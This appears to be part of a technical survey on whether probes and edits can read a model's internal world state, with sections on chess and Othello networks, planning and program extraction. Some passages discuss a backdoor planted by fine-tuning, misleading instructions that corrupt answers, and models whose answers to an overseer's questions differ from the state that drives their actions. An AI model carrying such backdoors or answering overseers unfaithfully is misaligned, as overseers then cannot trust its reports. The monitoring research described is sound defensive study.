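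When Qwen3-8B gave commands without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file in the log folder targeted a locked file. When it reasoned before each command, the rate fell to between 1.4% and 2.3%, even when the researchers deleted all earlier reasoning from the prompt. So in these eight-turn episodes, the model again mostly worked out the state afresh for each command, but this time in words that an overseer can read. In episodes twice as long, however, keeping the earlier reasoning reduced the error rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

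Outdated notes can also mislead a model. Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points where the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They then added a message that its lock had switched. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when it could see its notes and in 10 when it could not.

The activations did not contain a better record than the notes. Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model directly whether each file was locked, and scored its answers on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of locked from unlocked files and 0.5 is guessing. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the last stated setting was still correct, but 0.28 when the lock had since changed, because it tended to repeat the old setting. The scores of linear probes reading its activations fell from 0.83–0.97 to 0.47–0.69.

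An overseer who asks a model about each file or box in turn may not learn the state behind the model's next action, because the model may assemble a different state to answer the questions. When Mouseli and Moayedi swapped activations between two versions of the same history, the model's answer about a lock depended mostly on the vectors for the words of the question, while its choice of command depended more on the vectors for the earlier history.

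Frontier models can apparently keep much of their state in text. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that they lose little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when they frequently compress their history into a shorter text. Performance on long software tasks held up even when the models took at most one action before restarting from the compressed text. An overseer can read this running state without a probe. However, the model chooses what to include and how each action changes the text, so the overseer still has no transition rule to check.

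## What follows when the decoded state is right and the output is wrong?

Suppose a text says that Greg is a nurse. A probe on the model's activations decodes "nurse", but the model answers that Greg is a physicist. An overseer could trust the probe and reject the answer, or could conclude that the model didn't use the decoded fact, so the probe is a poor guide to what the model will do next. Two studies found such disagreements, one with short texts about people and the other with chess, and reached these opposite conclusions.

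### How propositional probes connect a name to a job

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) decoded statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Their texts draw on 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, which allow 4,260 statements. They trained probes to recognise the words and used a separate method to find which words belong together, rather than training a probe for each statement.

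For each value, such as "nurse", they averaged the model's middle-layer activations for that word and subtracted the average for all occupations. This gives a vector $u_i$ for each occupation. The occupation probe compares these vectors with the activation $Z$ of every token in the text:

$$P(Z) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_i\, u_i \cdot Z & \text{if } \max_i\, u_i \cdot Z > h\\ \text{nothing} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

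The threshold $h$ prevents the probe from assigning an occupation to a word like "lives". There are probes of the same kind for names, countries and foods.

To connect the words, Feng and colleagues built on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt. It found that a word's activation has one part for its content and another, called a binding vector, that links it to other words:

$$Z_{\text{Greg}} = f(\text{Greg}) + b_0, \qquad Z_{\text{nurse}} = f(\text{nurse}) + b_0'.$$

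If Laura is a physicist, the activations for "Laura" and "physicist" contain a different matching pair, $b_1$ and $b_1'$. Swapping $b_0$ and $b_1$ makes the model answer as if Greg and Laura had exchanged jobs.

Feng and colleagues looked for the directions that carry these links by removing a link and trying to restore it:

1. Take a text in which two people live in two countries, and move the binding vectors to their midpoints. The model can then only guess who lives where, so the correct answer has a probability of about 0.5.
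2. Add a small vector $x$ to one name and a small vector $y$ to that person's country, and subtract the same vectors from the other name and country.
3. Measure the average probability $F(x, y)$ of the correct answer. It rises above 0.5 only if $x$ and $y$ are directions that the model uses to link words.
4. Calculate the second derivative $H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F$, which shows which pairs of directions have this effect.

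They kept the 50 strongest directions out of 5,120. Swapping only this part of the activations between two names swapped their countries in the model's answers. The probes link each country, food and occupation to the name whose activation is most similar to its own along these 50 directions.

Most probes in earlier experiments learned only to match labels. Here the directions that link the words come from interventions, which give direct evidence that the model uses them.

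### Six facts and three kinds of wrong answer

Each test text gives a country, a food and an occupation for each of two people, making six facts in all. This is a closed world, because the researchers listed every possible name and value in advance. They trained the probes on sentences from a fixed template, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. Apart from testing, they used stories and translations only to set the thresholds.

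The stricter of the two scores is the share of texts for which the probes report exactly the right six facts. The other, the Jaccard index, is the number of correctly reported facts divided by the number of facts that are reported, true, or both. If five of the six reported facts are right, the index is 5/7, or about 0.71.

Feng and colleagues compared the probes with asking the model about each fact. They then made the model's answers unreliable in three ways. In one test, they preceded the text with an instruction to answer misleadingly. In another, they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, as an attacker might to plant a hidden fault, or backdoor.

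| Texts | Probes, all six right | Probes, Jaccard | Asking, all six right | Asking, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Template, misleading instruction | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Stories, misleading instruction | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Spanish, misleading instruction | 24% | 0.76 | 6% | 0.51 |
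| Spanish, backdoor | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

The misleading instruction ruined the answers but hardly affected the probes. The backdoor did some damage to the probes as well. They still got most facts right, but rarely all six.

The third test used gender stereotypes about occupations. The texts stated each person's gender, and Feng and colleagues checked whether the activation for an occupation was linked more strongly to "male" or to "female". Both the model's answers and the probe were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, although the difference was much smaller for the probe. They infer that the bias affects how the model links the words as well as how it answers. An overseer who relied on the probe would therefore still get somewhat biased readings.

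They conclude that language models often represent a text faithfully even when they answer unfaithfully, and that probes of this kind could monitor models in use. The results support this for small closed worlds. But with three people in the text, the similarity score did not clearly separate the second from the third. The texts also state every fact outright, and the facts don't change partway through. An overseer with a second, trustworthy model could instead ask that model about the text, which worked much better than the probes on ordinary stories. The probes are therefore most useful when the overseer doesn't trust the only model available.

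### Is the information missing from the output?

Later studies have found similar gaps between activations and answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on medical cases written by physicians. A linear classifier on the activations separated hazardous from benign cases with a score of 98.2%, but the model's written answers detected only 45.1% of the hazards.

The study describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. The 98.2% is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The 45.1% depends on the threshold for classifying a case as hazardous. A model could score every hazardous case above every benign one and still miss half the hazards because its threshold is too high.

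*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a case in which the main problem was the cut-off between "yes" and "no". A model that had to judge whether items were valid always answered yes, but the difference between its "yes" and "no" scores was generally higher for valid items, with a ranking score of 0.887. Choosing a better cut-off for this difference raised accuracy to 81%. An overseer could therefore get the information from the output scores without using a probe.

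A monitor can also detect a real problem that doesn't make the answer wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a linear probe detected corrupted information in a model's context almost perfectly but did not predict whether the final answer would be wrong. The study tested three ways of correcting the model when the probe detected corruption. Two of them, including prompting the model again, broke right answers about as often as they fixed wrong ones. Propositional probes are less prone to this failure because an overseer can compare the decoded fact directly with the answer.

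### Twenty-four chess models and an opponent that looks for errors

The chess study set a harder standard than being right most of the time. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity asked whether any chess model is sound, meaning that it never continues a valid game with an invalid move. If $W(s)$ is the set of valid continuations of a game $s$, and $m(s)$ is the model's choice, soundness requires

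$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every valid, unfinished game } s.$$

Unlike the compression and distinction measures by Vafa and colleagues, this test doesn't depend on a probability threshold, and a model fails it if there is a single counterexample.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained random games, and three contained games by human players or chess programs. Two methods trained the models to predict the next token, and two trained them to predict all the legal options. In each pair, one method trained the model normally and the other trained it together with a linear probe, which also rewarded the model for making the board readable from its internal state.

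They then had an adversary play White against each model. The adversary makes only legal moves. For every move it could make, it checks how much probability the model would give to its most likely illegal reply, and it plays the move for which this probability is highest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa).$$

Here $sa$ is the game after move $a$, and $M$ is the probability the model assigns. Each test began with ten moves from a training game, with 1,000 such openings per model.

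On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. But the adversary succeeded in 97% of games against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games. That model made an illegal move in about 45% of all games and wrongly declared the game over in about 50%.

The next-token model trained on 16 million human games from Lichess looked more robust when games began with openings from its training data, failing in about 38% of them. It failed in 67% of games after 20 random opening moves and in 86% after 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model had seemed sound because its own moves kept leading the game back towards familiar positions.

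No training game had more than 150 moves, and many models also suddenly became unreliable beyond that point. The rules of chess are the same at move 151, so Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models have no abstract board representation that is independent of game length. But the network's design may partly explain the failure. These models follow GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position in a sequence, and the vectors for later positions had not been trained. When the researchers repeated the study with the LLaMA design, which handles position differently, the models were even less sound overall, but some could still make legal moves after move 150.

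### Why a high average says little about the worst case

If errors are independent, the probability of playing 100 moves without one is

$$0.9975^{100} \approx 0.78 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.9998^{100} \approx 0.98.$$

By this estimate, even the worst of the models trained on the largest datasets should fail in only about one game in five.

All three models in the table did worse than expected when they continued games by themselves, and two did much worse still against an adversary. The last column shows results for a variant of the adversary that sums the probabilities of all the illegal replies it checks. All figures are for next-token models without a board probe.

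| Training games | Legal moves | Expected failures in 100 moves | Failures when playing alone | Failures against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 13% | 26% | 99% |
| 8 million by chess programs | 99.77% | 21% | 32% | 64% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 99.85% | 14% | 43% | 48% |

Some of the difference between the expected failures and the failures when playing alone may come from games that the model wrongly declared over. The adversary made little difference to the Lichess model, at least after familiar openings, but it sharply raised the failure rates of the other two. A high share of legal moves does not rule this out. The average error rate weights each position by how often it occurs in the test games:

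$$\text{average error} = \sum_s D(s)\,\mathbf{1}[m(s) \notin W(s)],$$

where $D(s)$ is the frequency of position $s$, and the bracket counts 1 for an invalid choice and 0 otherwise. A model may make mistakes in many positions that almost never occur, and these hardly affect the average. The adversary can steer the game to them. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the original version needed about 29 seconds per game on one graphics processor.

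A test on typical games therefore cannot establish coverage. The adversarial search cannot either, because it can only find failures. It also works only where the rules are already known, as do the measures by Vafa and colleagues.

### A correct board behind an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity used linear probes to read the board from the last layer and check whether the illegal moves came from a wrong internal board. Probes trained after the model was finished were right on 95.5% of squares for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games and 97.0% for the one trained on Lichess games. When they trained the probe and the model together, accuracy was close to 100% for both next-token models.

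They also built an adversary that chose moves to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible. They then checked whether each resulting illegal move was legal on the decoded board, in which case a misread board could explain the error. For the models trained on Lichess, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board, depending on the training method, compared with 4% to 14% for those trained on 10 million random games. The share was much higher for some models trained on small datasets, reaching 58% in one case.

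So in at least four out of five cases with these large datasets, the decoded board was good enough to show that the move was illegal, and the model played it anyway. An overseer could have caught those moves by decoding the board and applying the rules of chess. Feng and colleagues propose this use for their probes. The opposite lessons are therefore compatible, because the board passes the test of readout well enough to support a monitor, while the illegal moves are evidence that the model does not always use the board.

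*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models in games with hidden information. It compares the payoff a model actually gets with the payoff it could get by playing the best response to its decoded beliefs. This involves no editing, so it shows a loss even if the probe's direction differs from the one that governs the model's actions. But neither comparison can show where the information gets lost.

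### How strong is the evidence that the board is unused?

Balogh and Jelasity go further and conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their models. They base this partly on a comparison of two gradients, taken with respect to the last-layer vector $x$:

$$g_B = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{board}}, \qquad g_{NT} = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}.$$

The average cosine distance between the two ranged from 0.966 to 1.000 across the models, where 1 means perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the probe and the move predictor rely on independent parts of the vector.

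However, gradients of this kind mostly reflect the errors that remain after training. In a random game, the next move is an arbitrary choice among the legal ones. Even a perfect predictor would have a gradient towards whichever move came next, and this need not match the direction that would correct the board. For a probe that already decodes nearly every square correctly, the board gradient reflects only small remaining errors. We would expect the two gradients to be nearly perpendicular if the model did not use the board, but this could also happen if it used the board well.

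The second piece of evidence is that training with a board probe barely helped. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the adversary's success rate was 97.2% without the probe and 97.6% with it. The probe did help the Lichess model somewhat in unfamiliar positions. After 60 random opening moves, training with it lowered the strongest adversary's success rate from 86% to 80%, and a random-move opponent's from 50% to 34%. These gains are too small to make the model sound, but they suggest that the probe had some effect.

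The adversary that attacked the probe was also weak. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded 54% of the time, while random play succeeded 67% of the time. If the model relied on the decoded board, we would expect an attack on that board to succeed more often.

But these totals include other failures, such as wrongly declaring the game over. When only illegal moves count, attacking the probe caused more failures than random play in 11 of the 12 models trained on random games. For the next-token model trained on 10 million games, the rate was 13.4% under attack and 9.3% under random play. The adversary also tried to increase the error over the whole board, and many of the squares it affected may have been irrelevant to the model's next move. The link between board and move looks weak in these tests, but the evidence does not rule out a link.

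### Do the chess results contradict the board edits?

Karvonen edited a chess network, and Nanda and colleagues edited an Othello network. In both cases, the predicted moves changed largely as they should. Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion seems to contradict this, but their probes read only the last layer, while the successful edits acted on earlier layers.

Karvonen made the main edits to the smaller chess network at its middle and later layers. Deleting a piece at the last layer alone had almost no effect. The rotation in *MetaOthello* turned predictions for one game into predictions for another at every layer except the last. By then, the network has probably worked out its move, and the board information still present is left over from earlier steps. In Othello, this information is also slightly harder to decode. Li and colleagues found that the error of their nonlinear probe rose from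 1.7% at the seventh layer to 4.6% at the eighth and last.

A last-layer probe can therefore read a nearly correct board that no longer affects the output, even if the network used the board in earlier layers. Training such a probe together with the network might only teach the network to keep a copy of the board for the probe.

The notation may also matter. Balogh and Jelasity's models write a move as two tokens, a starting square and a destination. Their probes read only the vector for the token that ends a move, which the model uses to predict the next starting square. The model then predicts the destination from the next token's vector. If it chooses a movable rook and then moves it through another piece, the mistake happens at a vector the probes did not read. Moves with a suitable piece but a wrong destination were among the most common errors.

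These differences remove the direct contradiction, but they do not show that the 24 models use their boards. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit any activations, and Karvonen did not test the edited network against an adversary. The two studies' models also differ in their training games and notation, so the results from one study may not hold for the other's models.

### An experiment that would decide

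The missing experiment is to edit the board inside Balogh and Jelasity's models, layer by layer. Researchers would train probes at all 12 layers, for both tokens of a move, and label each piece by whether it belongs to the player to move. They would then remove or move a piece in the decoded board and check whether the model's legal moves changed to match. They would choose the strength of the edit using separate positions. The test should include both ordinary positions and those where the adversary had forced an illegal move.

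A second step would help locate the cause of each illegal move. The model may reply legally when one sequence of moves leads to a position, but illegally when another sequence leads to the same position. Researchers could copy the part of the activations that encodes the board from the game with the legal reply into the game with the illegal one. If the illegal move disappeared, the model's representation of the board was probably at fault. If it remained, the fault would more likely lie in how the model uses that representation to choose a move.

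*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) carried out a similar swap in a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a board game. It used 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves. While the model was processing one board, replacing its activations at layer 25 of 28 with those from the other board made it output the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the swap. Activations from an unrelated board did so in only 12 cases. The same swap at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing.

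Only a late layer mattered in that model, unlike in the Othello and chess networks, so researchers can't assume that the middle layers are the right place to edit. The experiment also replaced the whole vector at the position where the model gives its answer. By layer 25, that vector may already contain the chosen move, so the swap may have copied the move instead of the board. The chess experiment should therefore copy only the part of the vector that represents the board.

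A negative result would also need careful interpretation. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes trained without a penalty on large weights favour features that decode well but give the wrong results when edited. One of its test cases is a small random process with three hidden states, for which the correct prediction after any edit can be calculated exactly. Balogh and Jelasity's probes had a mild penalty, but the directions they found could still be unsuitable for editing. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that edits to activations did not reliably steer an agent's actions, even though changes to its written reasoning did. It limits this conclusion to the layers and kinds of edit tested.

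If edits worked at the middle layers of the chess models but failed at the last, the two sets of results would agree, and the models would stop using the board only at the end of the computation. If several well-tested kinds of edit failed at every layer, Balogh and Jelasity would probably be right that these models choose their moves without using the decoded board.

Edits might also work in ordinary positions and fail in the ones the adversary finds. This is quite plausible, because Nanda and colleagues found signs that the Othello model uses more than one mechanism to predict moves, and a shortcut could override the model's representation of the board in unusual positions. An overseer who had tested the edits only on ordinary games would then lose control of the model in the positions where it breaks the rules.

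## Could reading and editing stand in for a simulator when an agent plans?

A planner compares the results of actions that nobody has taken, so it relies on its world model in positions that may never come up in ordinary play. These include positions like those in which an adversary made the chess networks break the rules. A single planning step in Othello shows how planning with a simulator would differ from planning with a readable network.

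### One planning step, done both ways

Suppose Black has opened with C4, and White wants the reply that leaves Black the fewest legal moves. A planner with a designed simulator applies each of White's three legal moves to a separate copy of the game and lists Black's legal replies in each.

| White's move | Disc it flips | Black's discs afterwards | Black's legal replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | D4 | C4, E4, D5 | C2, D3, E6, F5 |
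| C5 | D5 | C4, D4, E4 | B6, C6, D6, E6, F6 |
| E3 | E4 | C4, D4, D5 | F2, F3, F4, F5, F6 |

By this rule White should play C3, which leaves four replies instead of five.

With Othello-GPT, the planner appends a candidate move to the list of moves instead of copying a board. It runs the network on "C4, C3" and applies the 64 probes to the vector for C3. Black is now to move, so the probes should label C4, E4 and D5 "mine" and C3, D4 and E5 "yours". The planner can then apply the official rules to the decoded board, or read Black's replies directly from the network's predictions. A network that had learned random games perfectly would give 25% to each of Black's four replies after C3, and 20% to each of the five after C5 or E3. A planner using the network would therefore almost certainly choose C3 as well this early in the game.

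Once someone has verified the simulator's flip function, its answers are right for every board, including boards that exist only in the planner's search. The network, by contrast, has an error rate measured on a sample of games. Its errors matter more in planning than the average rate suggests, because a planner picks the move with the best apparent result. An error in White's favour on one board may be the reason the planner chooses the move that leads to it. This is unlikely with three candidate moves, but more likely in a search several moves deep, which compares thousands of boards.

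### When the outcome is not in the text

Othello is an easy case for the network, because the list of moves determines the board. Suppose instead a household robot is deciding whether to open a drawer to look for scissors. Appending "the robot opens the drawer" to a text gives a language model the action but not the drawer's contents. A probe could at best decode a guess based on what drawers contain in similar texts. A simulator would not include the drawer's contents either, unless someone had entered them. But its designer could list the possible contents with their probabilities, and an overseer could see and dispute that list.

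An appended action can also distort the model's predictions, because the action is evidence about the situation as well as a cause of what follows. In most stories, a captain who orders the crew into the lifeboats is on a sinking ship. A language model given that order may therefore predict a shipwreck, although the order does not sink the ship. A planner needs only the effects of the action, and in a simulator an action changes only what the transition rule specifies. Karvonen's chess networks could have this problem, since they estimate the players' skill and predict moves to match. If a planner appends a weak candidate move, the networks may lower their estimate and predict weaker replies than a real opponent would play.

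### The case for reading the model instead of building one

The online essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes the most ambitious case for replacing simulators with learned world models. It accepts that people may never understand an advanced AI system's goals and plans, but argues that a readable world model would be enough. People could discard the rest of the system, then train a new policy on the world model or write a search algorithm that plans with it. The extracted model would serve as the simulator and contain far more knowledge than anyone could enter by hand.

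The essay argues that such a model is likely to be readable, mainly because complex systems that work together exchange information in a stable format, as two computer programs do. An advanced agent's planner may need any fact the agent has, because it is often impossible to predict which facts will matter for a plan. The agent's many specialised habits need those facts too. The essay therefore predicts that training will produce a single format shared by the planner and the habits, so anyone who worked out the format could read the whole model. It also predicts that advanced agents will update their world models as they run, which would require standard operations for adding a concept or passing on the effects of a change. People could then use the same operations to edit the model.

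The essay combines this with the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world favours certain ways of summarising it. If that is right, different learners should arrive at similar concepts, many of which should make sense to people.

It is less obvious that an agent would keep all its knowledge in one model. The essay's example is a system that plays chess and argues with people. If the two tasks never affect each other, the system can use two unrelated models. But if it argues with its opponent during a game, information has to pass between the tasks, because the argument may distract the opponent and the opponent's moves may reveal how they think.

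Some findings fit this picture. All the layers of Othello-GPT read from and write to one residual stream, and networks that learned two variants of Othello used nearly the same internal representation of the board for both. The essay also reports evidence against it. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model described the tower as being there but did not mention it when asked about Rome. The essay suggests that current models either have a unified world model that researchers have not yet found, or are not capable enough to need one.

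The more serious limit for planning is that a planner needs both a store of concepts and a simulation engine that runs imagined scenarios, and the essay acknowledges that most of its arguments apply only to the store. The need for a common format explains why the board in Othello-GPT would be regular, but not why the process that updates it would be. Researchers found many local rules in that process.

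### Unseen states and missing rules

The best argument against substitution is that no probe score covers states outside the test. Suppose testers draw $n$ boards at random and the probe decodes every one correctly. They can be 95% confident that the error rate $p$ is below the value at which such a clean result would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

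The safety bound for a full Othello game stayed above 99% at an error rate of 0.01%. To support that rate, testers would need a probe to read about 30,000 boards in a row without getting a square wrong, and current probes are far from this. The result would still apply only to boards drawn in the same way as the test boards, and a planner's boards may not be, because its own choices determine which ones it examines.

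Defenders of substitution can reply that a designed simulator is not guaranteed to match the real world either, since its programmers may have misunderstood a rule or left something out. Brodjian and colleagues give the example of someone who has seen half of a room and then turns around. A simulator can show only what its designers specified, while a generative model can propose a plausible other half.

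A perfect simulator doesn't ensure good plans, either. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced a robot's learned world model with the real simulator, which predicts without error. Planning still failed when the target was beyond the five steps the planner looked ahead.

This reply is persuasive where nobody knows all the rules, but weak for Othello or chess. A designed simulator's errors are also easier for people to correct than a network's. An engineer can notice that a warehouse simulator has no forklifts and add them for every route at once. When a network wrongly predicts that one route is clear, the overseer cannot tell which other routes have the same error.

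### Is a separate learned module easier to read?

With a learned world-model module, an overseer at least knows which part of the system to inspect. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes several families of these modules using the same four functions, one of which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A planner can call this function much as it would call a simulator, without describing the action in words. But the state is still a list of numbers whose meanings nobody specified.

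Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested what those numbers contain. They trained three kinds of model, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, to control a pendulum, a pole on a moving cart, and a simple arm. They call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. It must never give two different physical states the same vector, and its predicted next vector must match the one it computes from the real next observation:

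$$\hat f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the model's vector at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\hat f$ is the learned transition rule.

Probes read positions well, and in most conditions their error was 0% to 7% of that of a probe trained on shuffled answers. For velocities it was 3% to 22%, and models that learned from images did much worse than models that received the true physical state. A single image does not show how fast something is moving, so a model that learns from images has to work out the speed from several.

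The table shows results for the pole on a cart. Consistency is the $R^2$ between the vectors the model predicted ten steps ahead and those it later computed from real observations.

| Model | Input | Consistency | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | true state | 95% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3 | images | 64% | 9.5% |
| DreamerV3 | images and true velocity | 38% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2 | true state | 97% | 1.2% |
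| TD-MPC2 | images | 30% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | images and true velocity | 81% | 1.9% |
| LeWM | true state | 100% | 0.7% |
| LeWM | images | 97% | 10.2% |
| LeWM | images and true velocity | 99.6% | 1.3% |

Some of these models controlled the cart well despite predicting poorly. To find out how, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that choose actions and estimate rewards, and planned with its transition rule alone. The image-based models then performed much worse on the pendulum and the cart. The removed parts had been compensating for a bad world model, so an overseer who judged the world model by the agent's success would have trusted it too much.

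Probes can also miss bad predictions. In a control experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with the real simulator but added noise to its transitions. The probes still decoded the state perfectly, but the planner's reward fell. The tasks were simple and had no chance events, but the result still shows that probes can decode the state perfectly even when the transition rule is faulty.

A module can also fail to record the most important object in a scene. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a model whose predictions hardly changed when the action did. A probe for the position of the pusher, the object the agent controls, was off by 163 pixels on average, about the same as always guessing the average position.

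Training can make the state easier to decode. *PhyLatent* (2026) added physical quantities to the training targets and raised a probe's $R^2$ from 0.744 to 0.874 on a cube task. But it warns that a state that is easy to decode may not be well suited to planning, and *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) cites a case in which such targets improved decoding but not forecasts. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a trained module recovers each true variable separately, though in an arbitrary order and on an arbitrary scale. It also points out that accurate prediction alone does not ensure this.

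### Edits that have to last

One clear advantage of modules is that an edit can carry forward, because a module, unlike Othello-GPT, builds each new state from its previous one.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, measured how long edits last in DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, three models that predict what an agent will see in simple games and control tasks. They first replaced a model's activation with the one it would have had after seeing the real observation. In one platform game, this raised STORM's accuracy on the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit. The edit improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, although the benefit shrank over time in five.

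A planner considering an untried action has no real observation to copy from. Yao and colleagues therefore also tested ten editing methods that compute the change instead of copying it, several of which use probes. The best of these was worse than copying in eight of the nine combinations, usually by a wide margin. In DIAMOND's predictions of the survival game Crafter, copying improved accuracy over the next eight steps by 10.8 percentage points, while the best other method improved it by 0.3 points. Many of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. These modules can evidently keep a good edit for a while, but researchers do not yet have a reliable way to find one without copying.

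Training the editor on later predictions may help. Yao and colleagues optimised one method over four future steps and saw improvements on some tasks. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) also evaluates an edit over several steps, applying it once and then letting the model run unaided for twelve. But its editor is specific to one trained network, so engineers would have to fit and test a new one after retraining.

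### Turning a network into a program

Extraction aims to avoid these problems by replacing the network with ordinary code that computes the same thing. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this automatically for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i).$$

The function $f$ already has the form of a transition rule, with the input $x_i$ in place of the action. Their method, MIPS, makes it readable in four steps:

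1. Train the smallest network that gets every answer right on a test sample.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its behaviour.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers, which turns $f$ and $g$ into lookup tables.
4. Search for short formulas that reproduce the tables, and write them out in Python.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry. If the next two digits are $c$ and $d$ and the old carry is $b$, the extracted program computes

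$$\text{digit} = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad \text{new carry} = 1 \text{ if } b + c + d > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match. This is the method children learn at school, in base 2. For the machine that records whether it has read an even number of 1s, MIPS recovered the complete transition rule in one line, $s' = s \oplus x$.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, working from example inputs and outputs, solved 30 but missed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Each task took one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers as input, and Michaud and colleagues had already dropped any task that the recurrent networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS failed when noise put wrong entries in the lookup tables, or when a network stored a continuous quantity that did not form clusters.

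For most tasks, "correct" means 100% accuracy on test data. Michaud and colleagues proved only the adder correct, using the verification language Dafny. The proof covers every pair of 10-bit numbers, about a million, but it applies to the program and not to the network, which the researchers had only tested. They could prove the program correct only because they could say exactly what addition should do. With an algorithm that nobody had seen before, people would first have to decide what counts as correct.

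Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, extended extraction to a kind of transformer. Ordinary transformers store many features in overlapping directions, which makes formulas hard to recover, so Zhang and colleagues designed a Discrete Transformer that keeps each variable as a separate number. By the end of training, each attention head copies a single value from somewhere in the list, and each small feed-forward unit combines two numbers. Automatic searches then find a rule for every part. For the task of reporting whether the last two bits differ, the extracted program simplified to

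$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}.$$

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on test data for 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, one fewer than MIPS. MIPS cannot handle tasks with continuous quantities, such as a damped oscillator, but the extracted programs closely matched five of them. Zhang and colleagues did not prove any of the programs correct.

Neither method would work on Othello-GPT as it stands, because one needs a small recurrent network and the other needs a transformer built for the purpose. Size would also be an obstacle for MIPS, which tries every way of assigning $2^b$ clusters to strings of $b$ bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, and an arbitrary arrangement of black, white and empty squares on an Othello board takes 102 bits to record. Othello is also a task in which a state changes over a long sequence, and Zhang and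 colleagues warn that such tasks may need more layers as the sequence grows.

### Does the program match the network's steps?

A program can give the same answers as a network on a test but compute them differently, so the two may disagree on other inputs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing them at every stage. One function decodes the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another turns symbols back into activations. Researchers test readout by checking whether the decoded activations match the program's intermediate results. They test editing by replacing the network's intermediate results with the program's and checking whether the network still gives the same answer.

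Palumbo and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer that judges whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has five variables and ten conditions, and the network was right 99.76% of the time. Its first layer collects the conditions, and its second tries combinations of true and false values. The researchers wrote two descriptions of the neurons in the second layer, a simple one and a more detailed one based on decision trees.

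| Description | Wrong about the neurons | Changes the network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

These figures are upper limits with 95% confidence. The simple description preserved more of the network's answers, so a researcher who compared only the answers would have preferred it, but it was much worse at describing the network's neurons. To get these results, Palumbo and colleagues had to set the active neurons to a higher value than the threshold they used for reading them. Without this adjustment, the figures in the last column rise to about 13% and 25%.

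Their method also measures agreement only over a chosen distribution of inputs. If someone has proved the extracted program correct, it is therefore safer to run the program alone.

### World models that come with a certificate

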